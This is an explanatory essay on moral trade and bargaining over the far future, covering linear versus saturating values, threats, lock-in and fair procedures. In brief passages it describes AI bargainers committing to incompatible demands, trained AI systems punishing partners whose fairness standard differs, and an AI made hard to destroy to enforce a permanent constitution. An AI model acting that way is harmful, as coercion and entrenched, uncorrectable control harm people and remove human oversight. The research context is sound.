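The same trade could protect the locals if they were the minority. Their values are saturating, so an expansionist majority could satisfy them almost fully with one galaxy in 1,000. Forethought concludes that people who are unsure which moral view is correct should want to set aside a small share of resources for views that need so little to satisfy them.

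People could also trade because they have different attitudes to time or risk, or want different kinds of places. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Someone who cares mainly about the next hundred years might sell a distant galaxy cheaply for goods she can enjoy now. In the earlier example of patient savers, altruists owned only 2.4% of all wealth after 30 years, but trades like this could immediately give them a large share of the distant future.

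### When both sides want every galaxy

Groups with linear values have much less to offer each other. Suppose hedonists want as much bliss as possible, a second group wants as much wisdom as possible, and every galaxy is equally useful for either purpose. If the hedonists start with ten of the 1,000 galaxies, they can fill them with bliss and achieve 1% of their ideal. Swapping galaxies doesn't help, because any extra galaxy they get is one that the wisdom-lovers lose.

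People with two different moral views could both gain from a "hybrid good", which is valuable on both views. Forethought's example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If each side considers a hybrid nearly as good as its own ideal, the views are resource-compatible, meaning the same resources can satisfy both almost fully.

Suppose a hybrid galaxy is worth 0.8 of an ideal galaxy to each group. If each group starts with half the galaxies, they can fill all of them with hybrids and each get 0.8 instead of 0.5. But if the hedonists start with 1%, the wisdom-lovers already have 0.99 and would refuse to make everything hybrid.

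The hedonists could instead give up their ten galaxies in exchange for hybrids in some of the others. The wisdom-lovers lose the equivalent of a fifth of a galaxy with each hybrid, so ten galaxies can compensate them for at most 50 hybrids. To the hedonists, 50 hybrids are worth as much as 40 galaxies of pure bliss, so they end up with 4% of their ideal instead of 1%. They would get less if the wisdom-lovers insisted on a share of the gain.

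| Value of a hybrid galaxy to each side | Each side's result if both start with half | Most that a group starting with 1% can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that hybrid goods offer only limited gains to people with linear values, because two groups can at best double what they have, and a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid close to ideal on 100 different views. That is right if all the groups start with equal shares. But as the last row of the table shows, a small minority can gain almost a hundredfold from a single partner if the majority loses very little by choosing the hybrid.

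The welfare of digital minds might be a case of this kind. Most people may care little about how digital workers feel. But if making the work pleasant costs almost nothing, the minority who do care could pay for it without convincing the majority that digital minds matter.

This works only if the hybrid is very close to the majority's ideal. Forethought doubts that many such hybrids exist for two linear views, because the most efficient way to produce value is probably highly specific on each view. For example, if a mind can become wiser only by using computing power that could have produced bliss, a hybrid might be worth 0.5 or less to each side, and then neither would gain.

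Groups with linear values can do much better if they also share some lesser aim, as in the example of the million galaxy owners who all cared a little about happy civilisations. This requires partial agreement about values, whereas hybrid goods can work without any.

### Why similar views can have less to trade

Forethought suggests that people with similar values may gain less from a deal, even though we might expect them to find it easier to make one. For example, Annie and Bob both think worship is the most important thing in the world, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob both want congregations and places of worship, and both think nobody can worship two gods at once, so no hybrid form of worship would satisfy them. Annie and Claudia can more easily share a planet, with temples in the cities and wilderness everywhere else.

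The two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best are in the same position as Annie and Bob. Both utilitarians want to turn as much matter as possible into computers, so they would value the same stars for the same reasons. Either of them could make a better trade with someone who only wanted to live comfortably near Earth.

Competition for the same resources limits trade here, and similar values make that competition more likely but don't guarantee it. People with similar values may also need trade less. If Annie thinks worship of Bob's god is half as good as worship of her own, an equal split without trade gives her 0.75 of her ideal. If she thinks it is worthless or blasphemous, she gets 0.5 at most, and trading with Bob is unlikely to improve on that.

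### How much would people with the correct view own?

If the correct view is linear, and other people with linear values want something different, trade won't get supporters of the correct view much more than their starting share of resources. That share then largely determines how good the future is.

Forethought's rough guess is that, when the bargaining takes place, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as among people in general. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then about 10 in 1,000 of the people with linear preferences will be. This implies that about a tenth of all people have linear preferences, assuming that all the altruists do.

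Suppose everyone has equal power, and the nine-tenths of people without linear preferences give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for comforts near home. The remaining tenth then own nearly all the galaxies. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists end up with 1% of the galaxies instead of 0.1%. But if everyone else with linear preferences produces nothing of value, the future achieves only 1% of what it could. Hybrids worth 0.8 to each side would raise this to 4% at most.

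By the same calculation, altruists would have to make up one person in 20 to own half the galaxies and bring about a mostly-great future on their own. They would also all have to hold the correct view, and altruists today disagree widely. At Forethought's lower limit for partial convergence, one person in a million, the group would own 0.001% of the galaxies. A group that small could secure a mostly-great future only if its values were saturating or unusually compatible with other people's. Forethought accepts much of this. It thinks that if people could prevent threats, trade would fall short only where the correct view is linear.

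The guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear preferences balances two considerations. Very few people today care about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do tend to be altruists. But linear preferences may become more common among everyone else, because as people grow richer they may spend more on whatever they never tire of, such as copies of themselves. Forethought also thinks that reflecting with superintelligent advisors could plausibly make people much more likely to adopt linear values.

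Reflection could lead people to linear values, because someone who thinks it good to create a happy life may find no reason why the billionth such life should matter less than the first. But reflection could also put people off linear values. Given a choice between 100 flourishing galaxies for certain and a 1% chance of 10,001, a person with linear values takes the gamble, since 1% of 10,001 is slightly more than 100. Someone who believed her values were linear might decide that they were not if an advisor pointed this out. Forethought gives no evidence about which effect would be stronger.

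The outcome also depends on what converts to linear values would want. Suppose people with linear preferences grew from a tenth of the population to half, while altruists with the correct view remained at one in 1,000. The altruists' share of the distant galaxies would fall from 1% to 0.2%. But if a tenth of the converts became altruists with the correct view, that share would rise to about 8%. So if reflection gave more people linear values without bringing them closer to the correct view, those who already held that view would be worse off.

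### Should people reflect before they bargain?

Some conflicts look worse than they are because people have described their options too crudely. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) gives the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and both claim it. At first they think they can only divide it or fight over it. After talking, they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. They can then divide the orange in a way that suits both better than an equal split.

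Suppose the arborist places 90% of the orange's value in the seeds, and the baker places 90% of it in the rind. Half the orange is worth 0.5 to each of them. If she takes the seeds and he takes the rind, each gets 0.9. But if both placed 90% of the value in the seeds, no division could give both of them more than 0.5.

London and Mohseni prove a general version of this result for Nash bargaining, a standard model in which two people choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without one. Two people in symmetrical positions have a single resource to divide. It has two parts, which they can divide separately and may value differently. London and Mohseni show that both people can expect to gain from discovering this before they bargain. The expected gain is larger the less their priorities tend to coincide, which fits Forethought's point about Annie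 and Bob.

Part of the proof relies on the false assumption that Nash bargaining never leaves either person worse off when more agreements become possible. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky showed in 1975 that it sometimes does. In the simplest symmetrical cases, where neither person knows in advance who will benefit more, both can still expect to gain on average, but one may lose once the details are clear.

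Superintelligent advisors could look for distinctions like this on a vast scale. Two groups that both want a galaxy might find that one needs the energy of its stars and the other needs its planets. This could help even people with linear values, provided the two groups value the parts of the galaxy differently. It wouldn't help two groups that both want to turn everything into computers.

London and Mohseni's result is about people who come to understand their existing values more precisely. Longer reflection could change those values, which might destroy opportunities for trade. If the locals spent a century thinking and became expansionists with their own plans for the other 999 galaxies, they would no longer be willing to give those galaxies up. Growing rich could have the same effect. Forethought notes that many people would be nearly satisfied today by goods they can have enough of,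 but that once they have those goods, their remaining wants may be linear and much harder to satisfy.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some deals are possible only while people don't know what will happen, just as nobody can insure a house after it has burned down. In its example, Beth is cautious about her future wealth, while Bill comes closer to valuing every extra unit equally. Suppose there is an even chance that governments will distribute resources in space to private owners. If they do, Beth and Bill will each have 1,000 units of wealth, and otherwise each will have 10. Bill promises Beth 5 units if the governments don't distribute the resources, and she promises him 100 if they do. Beth ends up 50% richer in the bad case and only 10% poorer in the good one, while Bill gains 47.5 units on average.

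Deals like this would give people with linear values more resources in the situations where there is most to gain. But someone who wanted endless copies of themselves could make the same deal as an altruist, so altruists would not necessarily gain resources relative to their rivals.

A deal could also depend on the answer to a philosophical question. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava is strongly motivated to do good if moral realism is true, whereas Ben's motivation doesn't depend on it. They agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI arbiter concludes that realism is true, and that she will pay him if it concludes that realism is false. If many people made such bets and realism was true, those who most wanted to follow the moral truth would have more resources. Ava and Ben would have to agree on which AI to ask and how to word the question, and either choice might determine the answer.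 Enforcement is also uncertain, because a third party can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet and courts might not recognise a promise to hand it over.

These arguments favour exploring the options thoroughly before bargaining, but not always waiting until everyone's values have settled. An early deal risks binding people who later change their minds. A local might sell her claim to 999 galaxies for the last hundredth of the home galaxy, then conclude after a century of reflection that the distant galaxies mattered most. If she was right, it would matter a great deal who had bought them.

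## What could make a compromise fail?

Moral trade leaves both sides better off by their own values, but bargaining can also leave one side worse off than if it had never met the other. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice already eats meat, Bob can pay her to stop, which is a trade. But she could also threaten him by breeding animals she has no use for and saying she will mistreat them unless he pays. The threat works only because the mistreatment would be terrible by Bob's values. Whether he gives her resources for purposes he doesn't value or lets the animals suffer, he will probably think the world would be better if she had never been in it.

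Forethought worries more about threats to cause harm than about threats to destroy or withhold something good, because a threatener can usually put more pressure on the victim with the same resources by threatening harm. Threats can do damage even when nobody carries them out. People who hold the correct moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.

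### How much harm would spoil the future?

Suppose 99% of resources go to the best possible uses and 1% goes to carrying out threats in the worst possible way. If one unit of bad cancels one unit of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 98% of the best possible. If each unit of bad counts as much as 100 units of good, the future is worth 0.99 − 1.00, which is below zero and therefore worse than extinction.

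| Units of good that one unit of bad cancels | Value if 1% goes to carried-out threats | Share of resources that would bring the value to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 1% |

MacAskill tentatively estimates that, given our uncertainty about ethics, bads such as suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods. On that estimate, using 1% of resources to carry out threats would lower the total value by 5 to 11 percentage points. But the table's figures hold only if people use all other resources perfectly. If the other 99% achieved only a tenth of the good it could, a weight of 10 would bring the total just below zero.

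Someone might give bad outcomes extra weight because they think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Even a person who weighs the two equally could reach a similar result if extreme suffering took far fewer resources to produce than extreme happiness.

The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds, so people would carry out threats mainly when they had misjudged each other. For example, Alice might expect Bob to give in while Bob thinks she is bluffing. Superintelligent advisors might make such misjudgments rarer, but nobody has a good estimate of how often they would still happen.

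### Could people prevent threats?

The obvious remedy is to ban threats, as most legal systems already ban extortion, but existing laws leave gaps. For example, Bob may legally tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Defining a threat is even harder when people disagree about what counts as harm. If Annie plans to build temples across a galaxy, someone who finds her religion blasphemous might call the plan a threat, even though she would build them anyway. Forethought doubts that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

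Better technology for keeping promises could also make threats more believable. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains that AI systems able to make binding commitments could cooperate more easily, but could also commit to incompatible demands. If two AI systems each commit to fight unless they get 60% of a galaxy, neither can back down once they discover that their demands conflict.

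In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann proposes a defence that would limit the damage. An agent adds a "surrogate" goal to its existing ones, hoping that threateners will target the new goal instead. For example, Bob could have an AI system bargain for him and give it a strong aversion to a certain pattern of lights on an uninhabited moon. If Alice threatened to create the pattern and negotiations broke down, she would produce harmless lights instead of making animals suffer. The defence is meant only to make a carried-out threat harmless, so Bob might still have to give in to Alice.

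For this to work, Alice must believe that Bob's AI really cares about the lights and find them at least as useful a target as the animals. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* describes obstacles to both. Bob may not know which target Alice finds more attractive. He could make the lights more tempting by having his AI give in more readily to threats about them, but then he would get worse deals. He also doesn't want his AI to neglect animals for lights in its ordinary work, yet Alice may not believe in a goal that never affects what the AI does. Surrogate goals remain a research proposal. Caspar Oesterheld first proposed them in 2016 and later developed a more rigorous and general version, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

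Researchers have published little about threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to make them. Forethought admits it has not studied the problem in depth either.

### Which moral views are most vulnerable?

Forethought considers, for each of several moral views, whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future if that view were correct. The answer depends partly on whether the view sets an upper limit on value, and on whether it subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit or counts the two separately. The middle column of the table assumes that a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats.

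| Correct moral view | Mostly-great future if some threats are carried out? | If nobody carries out threats? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, goods and bads summed together, bads not weighed heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads summed together, bads weighed heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Upper limit, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| No upper limit, bads not weighed heavily | Doubtful | Doubtful |
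| No upper limit, bads weighed heavily | Unlikely | Doubtful |

"Doubtful" means trade would be enough only if the correct view were unusually compatible with other people's views, which Forethought thinks is unlikely. Preventing threats wouldn't solve this problem, because groups with linear values would still compete for the same galaxies.

The view that counts goods and bads separately is the most sensitive to threats. Suppose the good done with *g* star systems is worth *g*/(*g* + 1), so one star system gets halfway to a limit of 1, and the bad done with *b* star systems is worth −*b*/(*b* + 1). Humanity could reach about 10²² stars. If it used 1% of them to carry out threats, the goods would be worth almost exactly 1 and the bads almost exactly −1, for a total of about zero. If the lower limit were −10 instead of −1, the total would be about −9. With no lower limit, the total would keep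 falling as civilisation grew. On a view that weighs goods and bads equally and subtracts the bads before applying the limits, 98% of the stars' worth of good would remain, enough to come close to the upper limit.

On this view, one star system's worth of bad things would be enough to spoil the future, even if nobody made threats. The same share of the world's present wealth, which Forethought puts at $400 trillion, would be about four-millionths of a cent. People would therefore also have to eliminate almost all ordinary cruelty, neglect and accidental suffering, so the "likely" in the last column seems too optimistic.

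### Who gets to bargain?

Trade can help a minority only if some of its members have something to trade. Suppose one person in 1,000 would reach the correct view and act on it. If ten people chosen at random controlled all the world's resources, the chance that at least one of them belonged to this minority would be about 1%. With 100 people in control it would be about 10%, and with 1,000 about 63%. If only one person in a million would reach the correct view, the chance would be about 0.1% even with 1,000 people in control. Members of the minority outside the controlling group could still argue for their view, but they would have no resources to trade.

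Real rulers would probably do worse than a random sample of people. MacAskill thinks people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A sole ruler would also have nobody to trade with.

If power is widely shared, a majority might ban what a minority values most. Most rich countries prohibit MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which some people value a great deal but most don't. Suppose the expansionists have traded for 999 of the 1,000 galaxies and want to fill them with blissful minds. The locals find such minds distasteful and vote to ban them everywhere. If the best use that remains legal is worth 1% as much to the expansionists, their 999 galaxies are now worth about as much to them as ten galaxies of blissful minds. The locals lose nothing from the ban, so they have no reason to repeal it unless the expansionists can offer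 them something else.

### What if people bargain too early or too late?

An early bargain can bind people who later grow rich or change their minds. For example, someone who cares mainly about what is nearby might sell her claim to distant galaxies, then come to value them most. Such bargains would benefit anyone who planned far enough ahead to buy these claims, including people with a mistaken ideology.

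Waiting to make a compromise could also make it harder to reach. Forethought points out that people don't yet know what they would value after reflection, which may make them more willing to accept a fair process for deciding. Two groups might agree today to reserve half the galaxies for whichever view turned out to be less popular after a century of thought. Once 90% of people held one view, that majority would have little reason to make the same promise.

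### What if nobody is in control?

Competition could determine the future without anyone choosing the outcome. Even if nearly everyone had the same moral view, they might be unable to act on it together. Suppose two groups of settlers start with equal wealth. One keeps its promises to set part of it aside for wilderness and happy lives, and its wealth grows by 4% a year. The other spends everything on expansion, and its wealth grows by 5%. After 500 years, the first group has less than 1% of the total. To prevent this, an agreement would have to bind almost everyone who could expand.

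Ideas can also spread because they are catchy rather than true. Forethought mentions that some beliefs might be so infectious that most people who consider them adopt them, and so good at discouraging doubt that hardly anyone gives them up. People with such a belief might make bargains that are bad even by their own values.

### Which decisions might be impossible to undo?

"Lock-in" happens when an event greatly narrows how the future could turn out. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a dominant government could use AI to make a constitution permanent. The government would train an AI system to enforce the constitution and give it authority over the police and the army, whose robots would refuse to break the rules. It would store copies of the system in several places to make it hard to destroy, and occasionally reload the original to check that newer versions still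 had the same goals. Countries could enforce treaties in a similar way.

Technology that enforces agreements could make moral trade trustworthy. But if people used it to enforce their first bargain forever, they could not correct the bargain when they learned more about ethics. They might not even want to, because rulers could live indefinitely and design new citizens, whether digital or biological, to approve of the existing order. MacAskill notes that moral progress may have depended partly on new generations growing up with different values from their parents. People might also edit their own minds so that no argument could weaken their religious or political beliefs.

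Settling space could have a lasting effect even without a world government. MacAskill thinks star systems are probably easier to defend than to conquer, though he isn't confident. If he is right, whoever claimed them first could keep them indefinitely. This would protect against invasion those who kept their agreements, but it would also preserve an unfair initial division.

On some views, early atrocities could put a mostly-great future out of reach even if everyone later agreed about ethics. On these views, goods and bads count separately and there is no limit to how bad things can get, so future happiness can never fully make up for past suffering. Forethought considers this possibility interesting but probably of little practical importance.

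MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control.

### How good should we expect the future to be?

MacAskill estimates that humanity, if it survives, can expect 5–10% of the best feasible value. His figure was under 1% in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Some of the arguments in the convergence essay then moved him to nearly 10%, and he lowered his estimate slightly after analysing those arguments in more depth.

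He became more optimistic because even a small target is easier to hit if someone aims at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers found one because they were looking. Similarly, a minority that looked for the best future and traded with everyone else might achieve much of it. Threats, concentrated power and competition between linear views are among the reasons he isn't more optimistic.

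Forethought doesn't derive these percentages from a formal model, and any model would depend heavily on guesses. Suppose a future is worth 1 if people prevent serious threats, avoid a bad lock-in and give the correct view enough bargaining power, and worth 0 otherwise. If these three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 30%, the expected value is 7.5%. With 70%, 70% and 50%, it is about 25%, and with 30%, 30% and 15%, it is about 1%. It would be hard to show that any of these sets of guesses is unreasonable.

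The figure also depends on how we compare moral views. In one of Forethought's examples, we consider three views equally likely to be true. On two of them, which set an upper limit on value, common-sense utopia is worth 80% of the best feasible future. On the third, which sets no limit, it is worth 0.01%. The average is 53% if the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. If that difference is 100 times as important on the view without a limit, the average falls below 2%. Forethought thinks the difference probably should count for more on that view, but philosophers have no agreed way to decide how much more.

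MacAskill's conclusion that humanity has more to gain from improving the future than from making its survival certain needs a less precise estimate of the future's value. With an 80% chance of survival, the conclusion would hold even if the future's expected value, given survival, were 50% of a perfect future's, since perfecting the future would then gain four times as much as guaranteeing survival. But this comparison leaves out how hard each would be to achieve, and it assumes that survival is good on balance.

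Some researchers question that assumption. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks whether humanity's continued existence is desirable at all, and notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for how we would treat digital minds that we regard as tools. The Sentience Institute has also examined arguments about whether human survival and expansion into space have a highly positive expected value. MacAskill's 5–10% figure leaves out the worst risks of suffering, and even a small chance of them could outweigh it. For example, a 1% chance of a future ten times as bad as the best feasible future is good would subtract ten percentage points from that figure.

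## Could people agree on fair procedures instead of values?

People often accept a decision they dislike because they think the procedure was fair. Voters whose party loses an election usually let the winners govern, even if they think the winners' policies are unjust. A fair procedure here means a way of deciding that people accept as binding even though they disagree about what the outcome should be. If people could agree on one, they could decide what to do with the galaxies without first agreeing about ethics, and without leaving the decision to whoever makes the most frightening threats.

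### Choosing rules without knowing who you are

The best-known method for finding fair rules is a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not whether they are rich or poor, what talents they have, or which religion or moral outlook they hold. A man who doesn't know whether he is a believer has no reason to favour a law that punishes unbelievers.

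Even behind the veil, people might disagree about what to choose. Rawls thought they would secure equal basic liberties and then allow inequality only where it helps the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average well-being. Suppose three people could live in a society where each has 10 units of well-being, or in one where they have 9, 30 and 30. A rule that puts the worst-off first favours the first society, and Harsanyi's favours the second.

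In the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on a principle for distributing income before the students learned which income they would get. Real payments depended on the choice. About 78% of the groups chose to make average income as high as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Only about 1% chose the principle Rawls would have expected, which was to make the lowest income as high as possible.

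Weidinger and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments with 2,508 people, who chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group whose members had unequal advantages. People who didn't know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew theirs. They were also more likely to keep their choice after they learned their position and had a selfish reason to switch.

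These experiments suggest that a veil can make people less selfish about money and help. But the researchers hid only people's positions, while Rawls's veil also hides their moral views. If people applied his method to the galaxies, a woman who thinks wilderness is valuable in itself would have to choose as if she didn't know she held that view. She might object that this means ignoring the most important thing she knows.

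In his later work, Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. For example, a Protestant might support religious freedom because she thinks God wants sincere faith, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives. Such a consensus would be more stable than a truce, since neither would drop the principle if their side gained power.

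In *Justice Is Conflict*, Hampshire (1996) objects that such a consensus extends only to people who are already liberals. Someone who believes that God forbids tolerance of false religions won't give liberty priority. Many societies contain such people, and Hampshire sees almost no predictive value in the belief that modernisation will gradually win them over.

### Hearing the other side

Hampshire proposes that people share the idea that a fair procedure hears the other side, which is thinner than a principle of justice. They will always disagree about matters of substance, such as who deserves what, but almost every society needs courts to settle disputes, councils to debate whether to go to war, and inquiries to find out who was responsible for disasters. The detailed rules of these institutions are accidents of history, but he argues that the same standard of fairness applies to all of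 them.

He compares two deaths to illustrate how widely people recognise procedural fairness. The poet Alexander Pushkin died in a duel, and the playwright Christopher Marlowe died in a pub brawl. People have always felt that these are different, because a duel has rules that give neither side an unfair advantage.

Hampshire has an answer to people who see no value in fair procedures. He thinks private reasoning imitates public debate, so anyone who weighs the pros and cons of a decision is already hearing two sides. A fanatic who plans carefully therefore relies on hearing both sides, even though he refuses to hear his opponents.

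This answer seems too weak, because the fanatic can reason well without giving anyone else a say. He can consider every objection to his plan, reject them all, and then silence the people who made them. *'Audi Alteram Partem' but Why?* also argues that Hampshire failed to give the principle a universal foundation. It tries to derive the principle from an idea of procedural equality that everyone in a conflict of values could endorse, but the fanatic could reject that idea too.

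Hampshire himself doesn't think fairness always comes first. He would follow democratic rules when his side lost, unless the winning policy was so evil and destructive that it overrode justice. That exception is reasonable in ordinary politics, where people rarely need it. But in a dispute about whether to fill a million galaxies with minds that enjoy servitude, many people on the losing side might think it applied.

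### Why should the majority decide?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from what he calls the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be (*The Circumstances of Politics*). Some questions about the far future fit this description better than others. People who disagree about the value of wilderness could each look after different galaxies, but they would need a common decision about whether anyone may torture digital minds.

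In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, Waldron argues that everyone has a right to take part in such decisions on equal terms. He accepts that a majority's decisions bind people only if certain rights are secure, including free speech and freedom of association. But he thinks democracy loses something when judges have the last word on rights, because people disagree about rights as much as about anything else.

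Many people would like to protect minorities by building moral limits into the procedure, such as a rule that no vote may violate anyone's equal dignity. Waldron replies that this favours one disputed view of what respect requires over all the others (quoted in Eisgruber 2012, *Democracy and Disagreement*). If the rule protected digital minds, people who think such minds feel nothing would have lost the argument before the vote. If the rule left digital minds out, and they do have interests, the vote would exclude those with most at stake. A vote can't settle neutrally whether to include them, because someone must first decide who may vote.

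Waldron prefers majority rule because it treats people as equals and because large groups can be wiser than small ones, according to the London Review of Books' *The Dignity of Legislation*. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than the average voter. If 1,001 such voters each have a 51% chance of being right, the majority has about a 74% chance. But if they all repeat what one AI advisor told them, the majority is right only as often as the advisor is.

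Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, points out a gap in the argument from equality. Tossing a coin or following the opinion of one person chosen at random also treats everyone equally, yet hardly anyone wants to make laws that way. Waldron replies that majority rule gives each person the greatest equal chance of deciding the result. With 1,001 voters, if the others are equally likely to vote either way, one person's vote breaks a tie about 2.5% of the time, whereas a random draw picks that person 0.1% of the time. Estlund doesn't see why fairness should require the larger chance. People seem to prefer voting partly because they expect it to produce better decisions, and they disagree about which decisions are better.

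### Should people compromise over what is true?

David Enoch, who defends moral realism, thinks the right response to a conflict depends on the kind of conflict. In Marshall's interview with him, *shameless realism goes robust*, he imagines two people who can afford only one scoop of ice cream between them. One prefers chocolate and the other vanilla, so he thinks they should compromise, perhaps by choosing strawberry, which both like second best. Neither may insist on a flavour merely because they prefer it.

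In a dispute about facts, you don't have to compromise with someone you know is mistaken. If you know the way to your grandmother's house and your companion has it wrong, you don't have to toss a coin over which road to take. Enoch thinks moral disputes are similar. In an example from the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Taking Morality Seriously*, two people find a stray dog, and one wants to care for it while the other wants to torture it. The first should not compromise. If morality rested on mere preferences, they would both have to, so Enoch concludes that it doesn't.

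Manne and Sobel reply in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that what matters is how important it is for someone to get their way, whatever the source of the conflict. Suppose a married couple, Jack and Jill, share their evening meals, and Jack wants to start eating shrimp. Jill may refuse if she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, and equally if she just finds it disgusting. Trivial disagreements call for compromise even when they are moral. If two friends want to spend an afternoon volunteering, and disagree slightly about whether a film club or tennis lessons for troubled teenagers would do more good, neither should insist on their own choice.

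Their examples are convincing and weaken Enoch's case for realism, but they don't make compromise over the galaxies any easier. Suppose an expansionist thinks leaving the galaxies empty would be a tragedy, and a preservationist thinks settling them would be vandalism. Each believes that her view is true and that the matter is enormously important, so each could cite either principle to justify standing firm. At most one of them is right, and they can't use either principle to work out which.

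Enoch qualifies his view in a way that offers more hope. He thinks people may stand their ground on a question of fact when they are correct and better justified than their opponents, but should often compromise when they are no better justified. After a century with excellent advisors, the expansionist and the preservationist would have heard the same arguments and accepted the same evidence, so neither could easily claim to be the better judge. Either could still treat the other's refusal to agree as proof of bad judgment, but a modest person would find this harder to believe of an opponent who had reflected just as long and as carefully.

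Enoch also accepts that refusing to compromise can do too much harm. Manne and Sobel describe two people who can save a child only if they agree on a method, and who disagree slightly about which method is morally better. They should toss a coin, because both think saving the child matters far more than how they do it. Two groups with rival plans for the galaxies would be in a similar position if both thought war or extinction was much worse than the other's plan.

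### Three fair ways to divide the same gain

People who want to compromise still have to choose which compromise to make. Suppose two parties each rate possible deals from 0 (what they get if talks fail) to 1 (the best they could hope for). If party 1 gets *u*₁, the most that party 2 can get is *u*₂ = 1 − *u*₁². For example, a deal worth 0.5 to party 1 can be worth up to 0.75 to party 2. Three well-known rules for choosing a deal give three different results here.

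| Rule | Party 1 gets | Party 2 gets | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of each side's best possible gain (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 0.618 | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.382 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 0.577 | 0.667 | 1.244 | 0.385 |
| Largest sum of gains | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 0.375 |

The first rule gives both sides the same number, so *u*₁ = 1 − *u*₁² and *u*₁ ≈ 0.618. The second rule maximizes the product *u*₁(1 − *u*₁²), which is largest when 1 − 3*u*₁² = 0. The third rule maximizes the sum, which is largest when 1 − 2*u*₁ = 0.

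If party 1 insists on the first rule and party 2 on the last, they can't both have what they demand, because a deal that gives 0.618 to party 1 leaves at most 0.618 for party 2, who wants 0.75. If neither gives way, both get nothing, although either could have prevented this by giving up less than 0.14.

Each party could defend its rule in good faith, because every rule has a weakness. Which deal has the largest sum of gains depends on how we compare one party's gains with the other's. If we count each unit of party 1's gain double, the rule of maximizing the sum gives party 1 everything and party 2 nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that theorists don't usually count this rule as a bargaining solution, because it can leave someone worse off than with no deal.

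The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule doesn't have this problem, but its result depends on options that nobody was going to choose. Suppose a new law prevents party 1 from getting more than 0.7. Although the old deal of 0.618 each is still available, the rule now gives party 1 about 0.515 and party 2 about 0.735, because party 1's best possible gain has shrunk. The Nash deal stays the same, but Kalai and Smorodinsky showed that the Nash rule can leave someone worse off when better deals become possible.

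In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues call this kind of conflict "normative disagreement" and test how it affects AI systems. In one of their games, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 points and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. Bach has the larger total, Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between the two gives the largest product of average gains (3 × 1.5).

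Researchers trained AI systems separately and then paired them. The systems did slightly worse with these new partners when both had the same standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In a more complex game, some systems treated a partner's different standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

To reduce these failures, Stastny and colleagues gave each system a set of acceptable standards. When a system detected that its partner was following another standard, it picked again at random from its own set. The pairs then failed to coordinate only if their sets had nothing in common. But a flexible system is easy to exploit, because if it accepts two standards and its partner accepts only one of them, it will end up following the partner's. People therefore have a motive to give their AI negotiators only their favourite standard, and if both sides do that and their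 favourites differ, the negotiators will again fail to coordinate.

These were small games in which the systems knew each other's payoffs. Real negotiators could hide what they wanted, which would make it harder to tell a sincere disagreement about fairness from a trick.

### How do people choose a procedure for choosing procedures?

The two parties could vote on which rule to use, toss a coin, or ask an arbitrator. But they might also disagree about which of these methods to use, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. Hampshire accepts that people fight over the forms of argument and negotiation as much as over justice itself.

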